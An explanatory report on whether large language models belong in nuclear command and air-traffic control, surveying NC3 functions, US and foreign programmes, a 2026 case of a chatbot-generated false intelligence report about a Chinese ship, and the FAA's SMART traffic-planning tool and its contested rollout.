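# Keeping Large Language Models out of Nuclear Command and Air-Traffic Control

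## What would it mean to put a language model in nuclear command or air-traffic control?

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) comprises the people, procedures, sensors and networks a state uses to detect an attack, decide on nuclear use and transmit orders. Air-traffic control keeps aircraft a safe distance apart and plans their movement through crowded airspace. One error in either can kill many people, so those who want limits on artificial intelligence often use them as standard examples of systems that should exclude large language models (LLMs). An LLM is trained on very large amounts of text and produces its output piece by piece from learned probabilities; ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on LLMs. Supporters of a limit add that handing these systems to AI is a choice, and that calling it inevitable creates false urgency.

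Both fields have long used computers. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) points out that automation and some forms of AI have been part of nuclear operations for decades. General-purpose language models are new, and "putting AI in nuclear command" could mean anything from word completion in a text editor to a machine that orders a launch. Judging such a proposal requires knowing which job the model would do and how much would happen based on its output alone.

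### The five functions of nuclear command

Most public documents on nuclear command describe the US system. The Pentagon divides the work into five functions. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025), by a retired US Air Force general, gives their official definitions.

Force management is the assignment, training, deployment and maintenance of nuclear forces. It goes on every day, and people usually have time to catch mistakes.

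Planning is the writing and revising of plans for using the weapons. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of its nuclear handbook, describes how planners select targets, estimate how well each would withstand a blast and match weapons to them. They rate the result with a short formula:

damage expectancy = weapon reliability × survival before launch × penetration of defences × damage on arrival

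Each term is a probability. If the first three were each 0.9 and the last were 0.8 (invented values), the planned strike would have about a 58% chance of doing the intended damage.

Situation monitoring is the collection and assessment of information about one's own forces, possible targets and events in the world. The most urgent part is early warning. Infrared sensors on satellites detect a missile launch within minutes of liftoff, and ground radars then track the missile (Cortino and Murphy, 2026, *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*). The Department of Defense divides the warning process into four steps. Sensors detect and report an event (surveillance), analysts combine the reports with intelligence (correlation), staff check the automated displays by voice with the sensor sites (warning), and the commander of North American air defence judges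 how likely it is that an attack is under way (assessment). The aim is to have two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as radar and infrared, so that a fault in one kind of sensor is not mistaken for an attack. Much of the remaining material arrives as language, including field commanders' assessments, classified reports and open sources.

Decision-making is the review and consultation that precede any use of nuclear weapons. Advisers may take part, but in the United States only the president can give the order. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) traces this "sole authority" to a policy the National Security Council adopted in 1948, and finds that the authority rests largely on tradition.

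Force direction carries out the decision. Command posts send coded messages to missile silos, submarines and bombers. Force direction also covers ending an operation or disabling a weapon. In every known arrangement, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, a leader's order passes down a human chain of command, and nobody can ignite the engines by pressing a button.

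All five functions have to satisfy what Cortino and Murphy call the "always/never" requirement. The forces must always be able to carry out a launch the president has ordered, and no weapon may ever go off by accident or without that order. Software can therefore fail by being so cautious that it holds back a genuine order, or by letting a false one through.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate that nuclear command comprises 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. Shanahan adds that many ordinary military networks and sensors feed into these systems without belonging to them, which makes it hard to say where nuclear command ends.

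### The minutes after a missile warning

Long-range missiles from Russian territory could reach the United States in around 30 minutes, and missiles from submarines near the coast in perhaps half that time, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2021) on the command of nuclear forces. If the president wanted to retaliate before the attack damaged American weapons or the command system, then detection, assessment, consultation, decision and launch would all have to fit into that time. Analysts estimate that the mechanical and administrative steps would leave the president less than ten minutes to absorb the information, review the options and choose.

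The ten-minute figure applies to one scenario. Defenders of the present posture reply that the United States has forces able to survive a first strike and that nothing requires a president to launch on warning, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War?* In a slower crisis, Shanahan notes, leaders may have days or weeks. Still, the ten-minute case shapes much of the interest in AI. General Anthony Cotton, then head of the command responsible for US nuclear forces, said he would rather offer a president options in a couple of minutes than in a couple of hours, according to TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal* (2025). He was talking about preparing options faster and explicitly ruled out letting a machine decide. But faster preparation helps only if the people who receive the options don't need all the time saved to check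 them.

### Who keeps aircraft apart

Air-traffic control works in layers too, with different people and different amounts of time in each.

Traffic flow management comes earliest. Traffic managers look at the whole airspace, often hours ahead, and adjust routes and departure times so that no part becomes overloaded. When a storm closes a busy corridor, they reroute some flights and hold others on the ground. A poor plan mostly causes delays, but it can also send more aircraft into a region than its controllers can comfortably handle.

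Those controllers are responsible for keeping aircraft apart. Each watches a portion of the sky on a display and gives pilots headings, altitudes and speeds by radio. In US airspace with radar coverage, the usual minimum is five nautical miles between aircraft en route and three near an airport, or 1,000 feet vertically. Two airliners flying head-on at 450 knots each would close a five-mile gap in 20 seconds, so a controller has to spot a conflict well before they are that close.

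If separation fails, the last resort is the traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS), a cockpit device that works independently of the ground and has tens of seconds to act. It exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft, estimates how soon they will come closest, and first alerts the crew. If the danger persists, a synthetic voice gives an instruction to climb or descend. When both aircraft carry TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one climbs while the other descends. Pilots follow the TCAS instruction even if a controller has just told them something else.

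The distinction between planning traffic and keeping aircraft apart matters in current disputes. Phillip Buckendorf heads the company that builds SMART, AI-assisted planning software for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). In KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?*, he says that the tool serves traffic managers, while controllers still keep planes apart. People use "AI in air-traffic control" for both a planning tool like this and a machine that talks to pilots, but an error in the first causes a delay, while an error in the second can lead to a collision within a minute.

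### How an LLM differs from the older software

Much of the software long used in both fields follows rules that people wrote. Mishra and Reiner call a system deterministic when the same input always produces the same output, and they note that nuclear planners have historically preferred systems whose reasoning they can follow and verify. Rule-based programs in missile warning identify a launch and its trajectory, then pass the result to human operators for validation. Expert systems apply stored facts and rules to a case as a specialist would. The damage formula above is about as simple as such software gets. Two programs that apply it to the same four numbers must return the same answer, which anyone can check by hand.

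A narrow machine-learning model learns one task from examples, such as finding a mobile launcher in a satellite image or forecasting which part of an aircraft will fail. It stores what it learns as numerical parameters, and according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, a person who inspects those numbers generally cannot recover the rule behind a given result. This opacity predates language models. But a narrow model takes one kind of input and returns one of a limited set of answers, so engineers can run thousands of labelled images through it, count the mistakes and decide whether the error rate is tolerable.

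An LLM can take in open-ended input, such as a diplomatic message, a pilot's unusual request or a report in poor English. Rule-based programs fail on such material because no programmer foresaw the wording. This flexibility is a real advantage and the main attraction of LLMs for both fields. It also means that nobody can list in advance what the model will receive, which may include text that an adversary has written to mislead it.

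A language model can also give different answers to the same question. At each step it assigns probabilities to possible next pieces of text, and the surrounding software usually picks among the likelier ones partly at random. Engineers can turn off the random choice, but a slight rewording of the question may still change the answer, and officers in a crisis are unlikely to all phrase a question the same way.

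An LLM's errors are hard to spot because they are written as fluently as its correct statements. Training rewards text that fits the context, and false text can fit very well. A narrow classifier typically gives a confidence score with each answer, and engineers can compare those scores with how often the answers are right. An LLM's confident tone is a much less reliable guide to whether its answer is right.

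Testing seems to be the most stubborn difficulty. Engineers can specify what TCAS should do when two aircraft converge at given speeds and altitudes, then simulate millions of encounters. Nobody can write a comparable specification for "summarise this crisis", because there is no complete list of correct summaries. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* argues that, with any machine learning system, people can recognise a bad output only if they have some ground truth to compare it with. Aviation has recordings of vast numbers of real flights, which can at least supply test cases for a controller's task. There is no such archive of real nuclear attacks, and exercises are an imperfect substitute.

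Shanahan judged in September 2025 that LLMs were still "too brittle, skewed, and opaque" for intelligence analysis that supports nuclear decisions. Models have improved a good deal since, so they may be less brittle now. Better models make fewer errors, but they do not provide the missing specification or test cases.

### A ladder of roles

How much these weaknesses matter depends on what the output is used for. The roles below are ordered from least to most consequential, with an example from each field.

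| Role | Nuclear command | Air-traffic control |
|---|---|---|
| Office work | Completing phrases while staff type a report on weapons | Drafting a handout for trainee controllers |
| Summarising reports | Condensing a day's intelligence and diplomatic messages | Condensing weather bulletins and runway closures for traffic managers |
| Recommending | Proposing options for the president | Proposing routes around a storm |
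| Acting after approval | Sending a drafted message to a bomber base once an officer confirms it | Transmitting a new altitude to a cockpit once a controller accepts it |
| Acting alone | Choosing the network path for a president's order or, at the extreme, ordering a launch | Giving aircraft headings and altitudes with no controller involved |

Some of the nuclear examples are real uses or proposals. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* says that auto-complete is almost certainly in use already and that nobody objects. Mishra and Reiner report that language-processing software is often applied to communications and intelligence reports. Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command proposed using AI to choose a network path. He told the meeting covered by TWZ that a human operator would be unable to pick the safest of a hundred possible routes. He was speaking of AI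 in general, and an LLM would be an odd choice for the task. The nuclear example of acting after approval is hypothetical, as are most of the aviation entries.

Neuman's proposal shows why the software's role alone does not determine its risk. Software that picks a route for a message acts alone, on the highest rung, but it does not affect whether the president sends the message. Software that recommends a strike is on a lower rung but could do far more harm. The function matters as much as the rung, since a recommendation in force management might be to replace a valve early, while one in decision-making might be to fire. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* describes some features of lower-risk uses that fit this view: the stakes are small, people have time to review the output and clear criteria for judging it, and operators can isolate the system if it fails.

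The phrase "giving AI control of nuclear weapons" is too broad. Taken literally, it means letting AI launch them on its own, which no one has seriously proposed, according to the same article. The current disagreements are about AI-generated summaries and recommendations in situation monitoring and decision-making, where a person still makes the choice.

The person's role is usually described in terms of "the loop". With a human in the loop, nothing happens until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the system proceeds by itself and the person can only intervene. With a human out of the loop, the system proceeds and nobody can stop it. The difference between "in" and "on" matters when a controller is distracted, because no instruction goes out if the controller must approve each one, but every instruction goes out if the controller can only veto.

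US policy keeps a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's nuclear decision, as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025). Read strictly, "informing" would cover even the summary of an intelligence report, but *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* finds it unclear whether such pledges extend to the assessment of early warning at all. The article describes a hypothetical, fully automated chain that runs from satellite data to a high-confidence recommendation to the leader. A human is still in the loop, but has only the information the machine supplied, and automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own evidence or judgement) makes the human less likely to reject the recommendation.

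### Access and authority

Debates about AI and control often conflate a model's access, which is what it can read or send, with its authority, which is what it may decide. A system can have much of one and little of the other. TCAS reads little more than signals from nearby aircraft, yet its instruction overrides the controller's. People accept this because the device has one narrow task and engineers have tested it at length. An LLM that prepares a morning briefing might have access to thousands of secret reports but no authority to make decisions.

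That second arrangement may be less safe than it sounds. Shanahan worries less about machines launching nuclear weapons, which he thinks governments can prohibit fairly easily, than about AI outside the nuclear system whose output reaches decision-makers without their knowledge. For example, an analyst might use an LLM with no decision-making authority for an ordinary assessment, which then feeds a second document that reaches the people preparing nuclear options. Shanahan wants explicit disclosure whenever generative AI has contributed to an assessment that supports nuclear planning.

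Access to more information can sometimes help. In November 1979, a training tape got into a working US warning computer and produced a false alarm. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* argues that an AI limited to sensor data would almost certainly have mistaken the tape for a real attack, because a realistic tape contains the same data. Someone had to look beyond the sensors. An LLM with access to political and intelligence reports might in principle notice that nothing else pointed to war, but errors and planted documents could also reach it through many more sources.

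Allowing an LLM to send orders differs from allowing it to read information. By itself, an LLM only produces text. Developers can connect it to other software so that some of its text becomes a database query, a message or a command. This makes it what Mishra and Reiner's glossary calls an AI agent, a system that makes decisions and takes actions towards a goal. If the model is connected to a transmitter, a rule that it must wait for an officer's approval holds only as long as the surrounding software enforces it. Without that connection, the model cannot send an order at all, even if it behaves unexpectedly.

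## How far has AI entered nuclear command?

As far as the public record shows, no country has put a large language model into the systems that detect an attack, present the choice to a leader or send a launch order. Early warning relies on older automation, and American commanders have announced plans for more AI of various kinds. But LLMs are already common in the ordinary intelligence work that leaders use to learn what an adversary is doing.

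Most of the evidence concerns the United States, and much of it comes from speeches. Speeches and requests to industry show what commanders want and what the services hope to buy, but few public sources describe software in use.

### The American system, function by function

In force management, the Air Force wants a single AI interface to the maintenance data for its land-based nuclear missile, the Minuteman III, according to TechRadar's *Why the US Air Force wants AI* (August 2026). That data is now spread across about 60 disconnected systems, and the missiles may have to stay in service until they are 66 years old, or even 80. An LLM would suit this job because technicians could query dozens of databases in plain English. At the 2025 meeting that TWZ covered, Colonel Ryan Rose of the Space Force described software that would use trends in past data to predict when communications equipment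 needed maintenance or an upgrade, which is a typical task for narrow machine learning. In both cases, technicians could inspect the equipment before acting on the output.

General Cotton argued in 2024 that US Strategic Command needed AI for planning, to make use of terabytes of data it would otherwise lose. His examples were handling intelligence products and keeping track of the state of his own forces. He also said his headquarters did not have, and never would have, a machine like the computer that nearly starts a nuclear war in the film *WarGames*.

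The closest documented trial of an LLM took place at a different headquarters, US Space Command, whose duties include missile warning. *US Space Command APEX summit explores AI for campaign planning* (Oxford, 2026) describes a four-day event in November 2025 at which more than 70 leaders worked on the command's campaign order for 2026. Four teams tried three AI tools, switching tools after the first day, and used an LLM to combine their findings. Staff supplied the doctrine and manuals that the tools drew on, then checked the output. The plan covered space operations, not nuclear strikes, but the work resembles what Cotton wanted for his own planners.

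Situation monitoring has the longest history of automation. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, an article for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Agahi (2026) writes that American early-warning systems use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible launches. Agahi expects advances in AI to improve how these systems process, verify and present information.

That could create a new weakness. Satellite and radar reports are meant to check each other. If a single AI model merged them into one summary, an error in the model could distort both at once, and a commander reading only the summary would have no separate reports to compare.

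Cotton said in October 2024 that Strategic Command was "developing" decision-support tools that use AI under human leadership. That describes work under way, but he didn't name the tools or say when they would be used or whether they contain an LLM. His successor, Admiral Richard Correll, told the command's annual symposium in August 2026 that the Pentagon was modernising nuclear command and integrating AI, according to Defense Daily's *STRATCOM*. He listed the two as parts of one large modernisation effort, which doesn't establish that the AI is going into nuclear command.

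For force direction, the main public idea is still Major General Neuman's proposal that AI choose the network path for a president's order. Neuman also said that people must stay in the loop, because nobody could tell whether an AI's output was sound if its data were corrupt. These statements are hard to reconcile, because an operator who cannot work out the safest of a hundred routes would struggle to notice if the software chose a bad one. But Neuman seems to have meant a narrower check, since he described the person's job as making sure that the transmitted data is right. A person can do that by comparing the message that arrives with the one that was sent, whichever route it took.

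In March 2026, Strategic Command also invited companies and universities to join an "NC3 Innovation Alliance" under a shared research agreement, according to Defense Daily's *STRATCOM Wants Innovation Alliance To Advance NC3 Technologies*. Researchers from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, went to the 2026 symposium to discuss "emerging findings" on bringing AI into nuclear command (Cortino 2026, *IST at STRATCOM*). All this work seems to be at an early stage, although classified programmes may be further along.

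The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026) makes the bolder claim that AI is already entering parts of the nuclear enterprise, and lists intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support. Most of these broad areas lie partly or wholly outside nuclear command as the Pentagon defines it. The claim is well supported for the intelligence that surrounds nuclear command, but there is much less public evidence that AI is entering the warning and launch systems themselves.

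### Russia, China, Britain and France

Russia has the best-known example of automation in nuclear command, which predates large language models by decades. Soviet engineers built Perimeter in the 1980s so that the country could retaliate even if a first strike killed its leaders. According to former Soviet officers, the leadership would switch it on during a crisis. Sensors would then monitor for signs of nuclear explosions, and the system would check whether it could still reach the military high command. If it could not, a small crew in a deep bunker could launch rockets that broadcast firing orders to the surviving missiles. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service. The officers describe a system that follows fixed rules and leaves the last step to a human crew. It is unknown whether Russia has since added machine learning.

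The evidence from China concerns military intelligence and reveals nothing about the country's nuclear command. NZ Herald's *The name is Bot, James Bot* (June 2025) describes the security company Recorded Future's study of Chinese military purchases and patents. Records from early 2025 showed contractors adopting the Chinese model DeepSeek within about two months of its release. A military research academy had applied for a patent on a model that would draft operational plans and help analysts assess enemy forces. Recorded Future could often see that the military had bought generative AI and servers, but not what they were for.

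Chinese companies also advertise AI that tracks American forces, including bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), one firm, Jing'an, claimed to have followed more than 100 US warships and dozens of military aircraft in early 2026 by cross-checking ship and flight data. It also claimed to have tracked B-52 patrols in October 2025. The firm deleted one of its recordings and did not answer questions. American officials doubted that such firms could penetrate stealth communications, and the claims may be little more than marketing. If Chinese leaders came to rely on such tools, a tracking error could make a routine patrol look like preparation for an attack.

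Very little is public about AI in British or French nuclear command. Both governments have pledged to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions. Each also keeps at least one missile submarine hidden at sea at all times, so neither has to fire before an incoming strike lands. This weakens the case for using AI to save minutes. Britain shares in American early warning through the radar at Fylingdales in Yorkshire, so a change in how the United States processes warning data could affect the warnings Britain receives. Even less is known about India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

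### How AI reaches a leader from outside

A leader deciding about nuclear weapons will already have views on whether the adversary is bluffing, what its forces are doing and how a conventional war is going. Those views come mostly from intelligence staff who have no part in nuclear command and are quickly adopting AI.

The CIA has developed a tool that creates AI versions of foreign leaders to help analysts assess their positions, according to the NZ Herald. If an analyst uses it to judge how a rival president would respond to a threat, and the conclusion goes into a briefing, the US president may then base a nuclear decision partly on a simulated conversation. This could happen without breaking any rule about who can order a launch and without any AI in a nuclear system.

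General-purpose chatbots are the most widespread example. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its staff access to commercial models, initially for unclassified work. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said it would let personnel do research, format documents and analyse video or images, as quoted in The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report*. A month later, in an "AI Acceleration Strategy", he ordered the department to give its three million military and civilian personnel access to leading models "at all classification levels", according to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*. Officials justify the hurry partly by saying they fear falling behind China.

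More than 1.3 million people had used GenAI.mil within five months and had sent it tens of millions of prompts, according to TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'*. Three million people are supposed to get access, a figure that some reports give as the number of users. OpenAI announced in February 2026 that ChatGPT would be available on the platform, and Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* lists later agreements with SpaceXAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon. The Pentagon's dealings with Anthropic broke down for a time over the uses the company would allow.

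Targeting software is more specialised, and the US military relied on it heavily in its 2026 war with Iran. On 28 February, an American missile hit a primary school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 100 children. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, drawing on the *Los Angeles Times*, reports that investigators found the military had missed an intelligence analyst's note and that its systems did not share data with one another. The Western Journal's *'More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons'*, citing Bloomberg, also reports outdated intelligence, flawed imagery and too much reliance on the Maven Smart System, an AI-enabled targeting platform.

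People disagree about how much AI was to blame. The Western Journal also quotes Justin Lynch of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, who told the Daily Caller News Foundation that bad map information might explain the strike, as it did the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. Some people see Minab as a reason to develop better AI, which they hope will connect the systems that failed to share the note. Whatever AI's share of the blame, people chose a target using faulty information that software had helped to assemble. In a war between nuclear powers, a similar mistake could lead to a strike on a nuclear base or a warning radar.

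AI has also entered work aimed at an adversary's nuclear forces. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* (June 2026) links it to "left of launch" operations, which try to disable enemy missiles before launch. An adversary that feared such an attack would have a reason to fire early, whatever software its own command system used.

### The Chinese vessel

The clearest known case of an LLM error moving up a military chain of command happened in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. It became public on 18 September in a CNN story, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026).

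An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the cargo list of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The intelligence came from Special Operations Command Pacific, a headquarters in Hawaii. The chatbot combined publicly available information with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other transmissions) and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.

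The analyst used AI again to write up this conclusion as a standard intelligence report, then circulated it. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* points out that military decision-makers are used to treating such reports as reliable. Readers might have asked where the conclusion came from if they had seen it in a chatbot's answer, but the report looked like any other.

The report circulated across the US military, and commanders prepared to intercept the ship. Four sources told CNN about the move to intercept. Two said that armed personnel were getting ready to board, and two that military aircraft were already in the air, according to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*. Shortly before the operation was due to start, officials looked at the intelligence more closely and discovered that the analyst had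 used a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. The military called the operation off. The ship continued its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, though other accounts do not mention this.

One source told CNN that the report was "entirely false" and that it "almost started a war". The second remark is a guess about how China would have reacted. The Maritime Executive takes a calmer view. It says a boarding would almost certainly have caused a serious diplomatic incident, but officials caught the mistake in time, so it only wasted resources.

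All the detailed accounts come from CNN's anonymous sources, so a dozen articles amount to one piece of evidence. Neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific answered CNN's questions. The Western Journal attributes the story to the Pentagon, but the accounts based on CNN's reporting include no official confirmation. The central claim has four sources, which is a fairly strong basis, but the details that rest on two are less certain.

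The sources also described conditions that make a repeat likely. Other AI "hallucinations" (false statements that a model presents as fact) have turned up in the intelligence community. Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report 'Almost Started A War'* reports that different parts of the government use different tools and have no common standard for checking the output. Officials said the technology had increased the pressure on analysts to work faster, and several thought younger analysts trusted it too readily.

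The chatbot had no authority over the ship or the aircraft. It influenced the operation because an analyst believed its answer, or at least passed it on, and others believed the analyst. A report on an adversary's missile movements could reach the staff who prepare nuclear options in the same way. Under General Shanahan's proposed disclosure rule, the ship report would have carried a disclosure label, and commanders might have checked the report before aircraft took off.

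### What remains secret

CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying or which chatbot the analyst used. The use of secret signals intelligence suggests the tool had access to classified data, but that does little to identify who built it. A former senior official told CNN that the government's internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". It is also unclear what checks the report went through before it circulated, and whether the analyst doubted the chatbot's answer.

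Less is known publicly about nuclear command itself. The Pentagon's AI strategy is meant for all its personnel, which would include Strategic Command's staff, but no published figures show how many of them use chatbots or for what. Outsiders do not know whether the decision-support tools that Cotton mentioned in 2024 are now in use, or whether an AI-written assessment has ever reached the people who prepare nuclear options.

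No LLM has been confirmed in nuclear command, but because of secrecy, this is weak evidence that there isn't one. The false report about the ship spread throughout the US military, yet the public learned of it only months later, when several people told reporters. Far fewer people would know about a similar error inside a nuclear headquarters.

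## How far has AI entered air-traffic control, and who must approve it?

AI now helps plan air traffic across the United States, but no aviation authority is publicly known to let an LLM give instructions to aircraft. The public record on air-traffic control is much fuller than the one on nuclear command because the FAA is a civilian agency whose head testifies in open hearings. Most of that record concerns SMART, the planning software the FAA began using in September 2026.

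### What SMART computes

SMART stands for Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories. Air Space Intelligence, a Boston company, builds it under a 12-year, $875 million contract that the FAA awarded in June 2026. The contract also pays for new traffic-flow software at the FAA's national Command Center in Virginia, and SMART runs as an enhancement within that software, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Rolls Out AI-Enabled Air Traffic Control Tool at DC Airports*.

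The FAA's SMART software draws on about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths, airport capacity and controller staffing. MeriTalk's *House Democrats Seek GAO Audit of FAA’s AI-Based Air Traffic Tools* also lists air-traffic control communications. SMART predicts where traffic will build up and compares demand with what the airports and airspace can handle. It then recommends routes and departure times to relieve congestion, and updates them as conditions change. The FAA fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* calls it a "planning layer" that works alongside existing systems.

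Air Space Intelligence's *FlywayS™ Platform*, the maker's page for a similar product that dispatchers at Alaska Airlines already use, gives a rough idea of the method. It lists data fusion, trajectory prediction, simulation in four dimensions (space plus time) and recommendations. In May 2026 Bryan Bedford, the head of the FAA, said that the three companies then competing for the work had each built a "digital twin", a running software model of the airspace. CAPA's *US FAA Administrator* (2026) quotes him as saying that all three reproduced how the airspace works "at about a 96% confidence level". He didn't explain what the figure measured, and a model could do very well on ordinary days but badly in thunderstorms, when planners need it most.

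None of this requires an LLM. FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* describes the technology as predictive AI. Shepardson's *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool* reports that Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy has called it essentially "dumb AI". Ryan's *Duffy* (2026) reports that he also said the tools his department was considering differ from the general-purpose models that have caused wider alarm. These descriptions suggest narrow machine learning combined with simulation.

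The FAA has not published a list of the models inside SMART, although members of Congress asked for one in October. If the "communications" among SMART's inputs are speech or free text, some component must process language, and it could be an LLM or something much simpler. On the available evidence, an LLM probably does not produce the forecasts or recommendations, but nobody outside the project can rule one out elsewhere in the software.

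Some of the criticism assumes that SMART is a generative model. In a letter of 13 October, 23 House Democrats worried that it might "hallucinate safety-critical information", which is a fault of generative models. A forecasting model is more likely to put a storm in the wrong place or underestimate how many flights a route can take, and those errors could mislead a planner just as badly.

The FAA has had little known contact with language models. In 2023 the Transportation Department's list of AI uses included ChatGPT as a coding aid in the FAA's air-traffic branch. The FAA then called the entry a mistake and denied using ChatGPT in any of its systems, according to FedScoop's *FAA says it does not use ChatGPT in any systems*. That same year MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the government, presented a prototype for transcribing recorded conversations between controllers and pilots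 and studying them for safety trends. The prototype took no part in the conversations. FedScoop's *MITRE researched air traffic language AI tool for FAA, documents show* mentions a brief trial of ChatGPT on such dialogue, with results that MITRE called "surprisingly good".

### A stormy afternoon

Bedford told the House aviation subcommittee on 1 December that nineteen flights bound for Reagan National Airport had to divert because a storm moved faster than the FAA's weather picture showed. He said SMART's forecasts could have helped planners find routes around the storm, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation*. A similar hypothetical case, with invented figures, shows where the software's work would end.

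At noon, SMART forecasts that thunderstorms will block the western approach to Washington from four o'clock. Airlines have scheduled 50 arrivals between four and five, and the remaining airspace has room for 35. The software recommends delaying the departure of 15 flights so they arrive after five, and sending 10 of the others around the storm's southern edge.

FAA specialists in Washington analyse the recommendation and forward it to the Command Center, which sends it to the relevant facilities. Local managers there decide whether to use it, as Ryan (2026) explains in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*. The managers accept, so fifteen aircraft wait on the ground and ten take the longer route. Every step so far is traffic flow management.

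At twenty past four, two of the rerouted aircraft are converging at the same altitude. The controller responsible for that airspace sees the conflict on a radar display and tells one pilot to descend, with no involvement from SMART. Bedford says the systems controllers use for this task, called separation, operate separately from SMART.

The plan still affects the controller's workload. If the storm drifts south, ten aircraft will be heading into a shrinking gap, and the controller will have to turn them one at a time. Managers can stop more flights from joining the route, but they cannot recall the ones already on it.

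The FAA's own wording makes it slightly unclear how separate SMART is from controllers' work. In its fact sheet, the agency says controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft separated and adds, "SMART helps them do that." FedScoop's launch coverage reports that the tool is meant to cut delays and cancellations rather than improve safety. Both can be true, since fewer surprises make a controller's job easier. But the agency can't easily claim that the tool helps controllers while treating it as irrelevant to their work.

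### The argument over the launch

Duffy defended SMART at its launch by promising that a human would always manage American airspace. Bedford argues for it on grounds of efficiency. OPB's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026) quotes him calling the present system safe but "woefully unorganized" and complaining that none of the FAA's facilities can see the whole national airspace in one picture. In May he estimated the possible savings in crew, fuel and maintenance costs at about a billion dollars a month.

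Phillip Buckendorf, who runs Air Space Intelligence, told KUNR that "the machine never makes a decision". He compared the tool to a chess aid that lets traffic managers see four or five moves ahead. On its website, however, the company suggests a larger role for its technology, advertising that the FAA and major airlines are "building the next air traffic control system" with the firm.

Representative Don Beyer, whose Virginia district includes Reagan National, called for an immediate suspension on the day of the launch and objected to the use of his constituents as "guinea pigs". By 2 October he had spoken to Bedford, and Graham (2026) reports in *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* that he described "a good conversation" that had eased some of his worries. A week later he helped lead a letter from more than two dozen lawmakers asking the FAA to pause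 the tool. In a statement quoted in FedScoop's *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace*, he still wanted controllers' feedback and independently verified tests, with the findings made public.

The National Air Traffic Controllers Association stated that it had not been involved in designing, testing or implementing SMART and so could not speak to its effect on the workforce. TPR's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026) describes this as the union distancing itself. The statement means that the FAA launched the tool without help from the union whose members would be among the first to notice a bad plan, though it is not evidence that the tool is dangerous.

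The FAA is also thousands of certified controllers short of full staffing, and many of those it has work mandatory overtime. Supporters of SMART argue that smoother traffic would reduce the pressure on them. The lawmakers behind the October letter worried that overworked controllers would be more prone to automation bias. Dave Riley, a controller for more than 20 years, called the tool "a step in the right direction" but said it would do little about the shortage. The FAA has not published measurements of controllers' workload with and without SMART, which would help show whether the tool reduces the pressure on them.

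Airlines have been more supportive in public than in private. United's chief executive praised SMART at its launch, and Delta's said his company was helping to develop it, according to ExecutiveGov's *FAA Launches AI-Supported SMART Airspace Planning Tool*. Jalopnik's *FAA Announces AI Models To Fix Its Safety And Congestion Issues* quotes an FAA adviser, Steve Fulton, who had told Aviation Week months before the launch that operators were warning the agency, "You're going too fast."

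### From three airports to the whole country

The FAA had planned a 90-day evaluation around Washington before any national rollout. On 10 November, 50 days in, it expanded SMART to all 22 centres that control en route traffic. The agency reported that the system had helped reroute 180 flights since September, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel per flight.

That is fewer than four flights a day, and about 30 hours saved in total. The figure also depends on an estimate of how long the flights would have taken on their original routes, and the FAA didn't show how it made that estimate. Even if the FAA's averages are accurate, they measure efficiency, not how often the recommendations were wrong or how often managers turned them down.

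Three days after the expansion, flights across the country stopped for nearly five hours, and cancellations affected an estimated 1.5 million passengers. CNA's *US lawmakers raise alarm at FAA decision to deploy aviation AI tool* attributes the outage to an FAA telecommunications fault, so the outage is not evidence against SMART. But it made Congress less willing to trust the FAA's assurances. On 24 November, two dozen House Democrats criticised the "sudden expansion of a largely untested system" and cited reports that the agency may have retaliated against employees who raised safety concerns. The FAA declined to comment publicly and said it would respond to the lawmakers directly.

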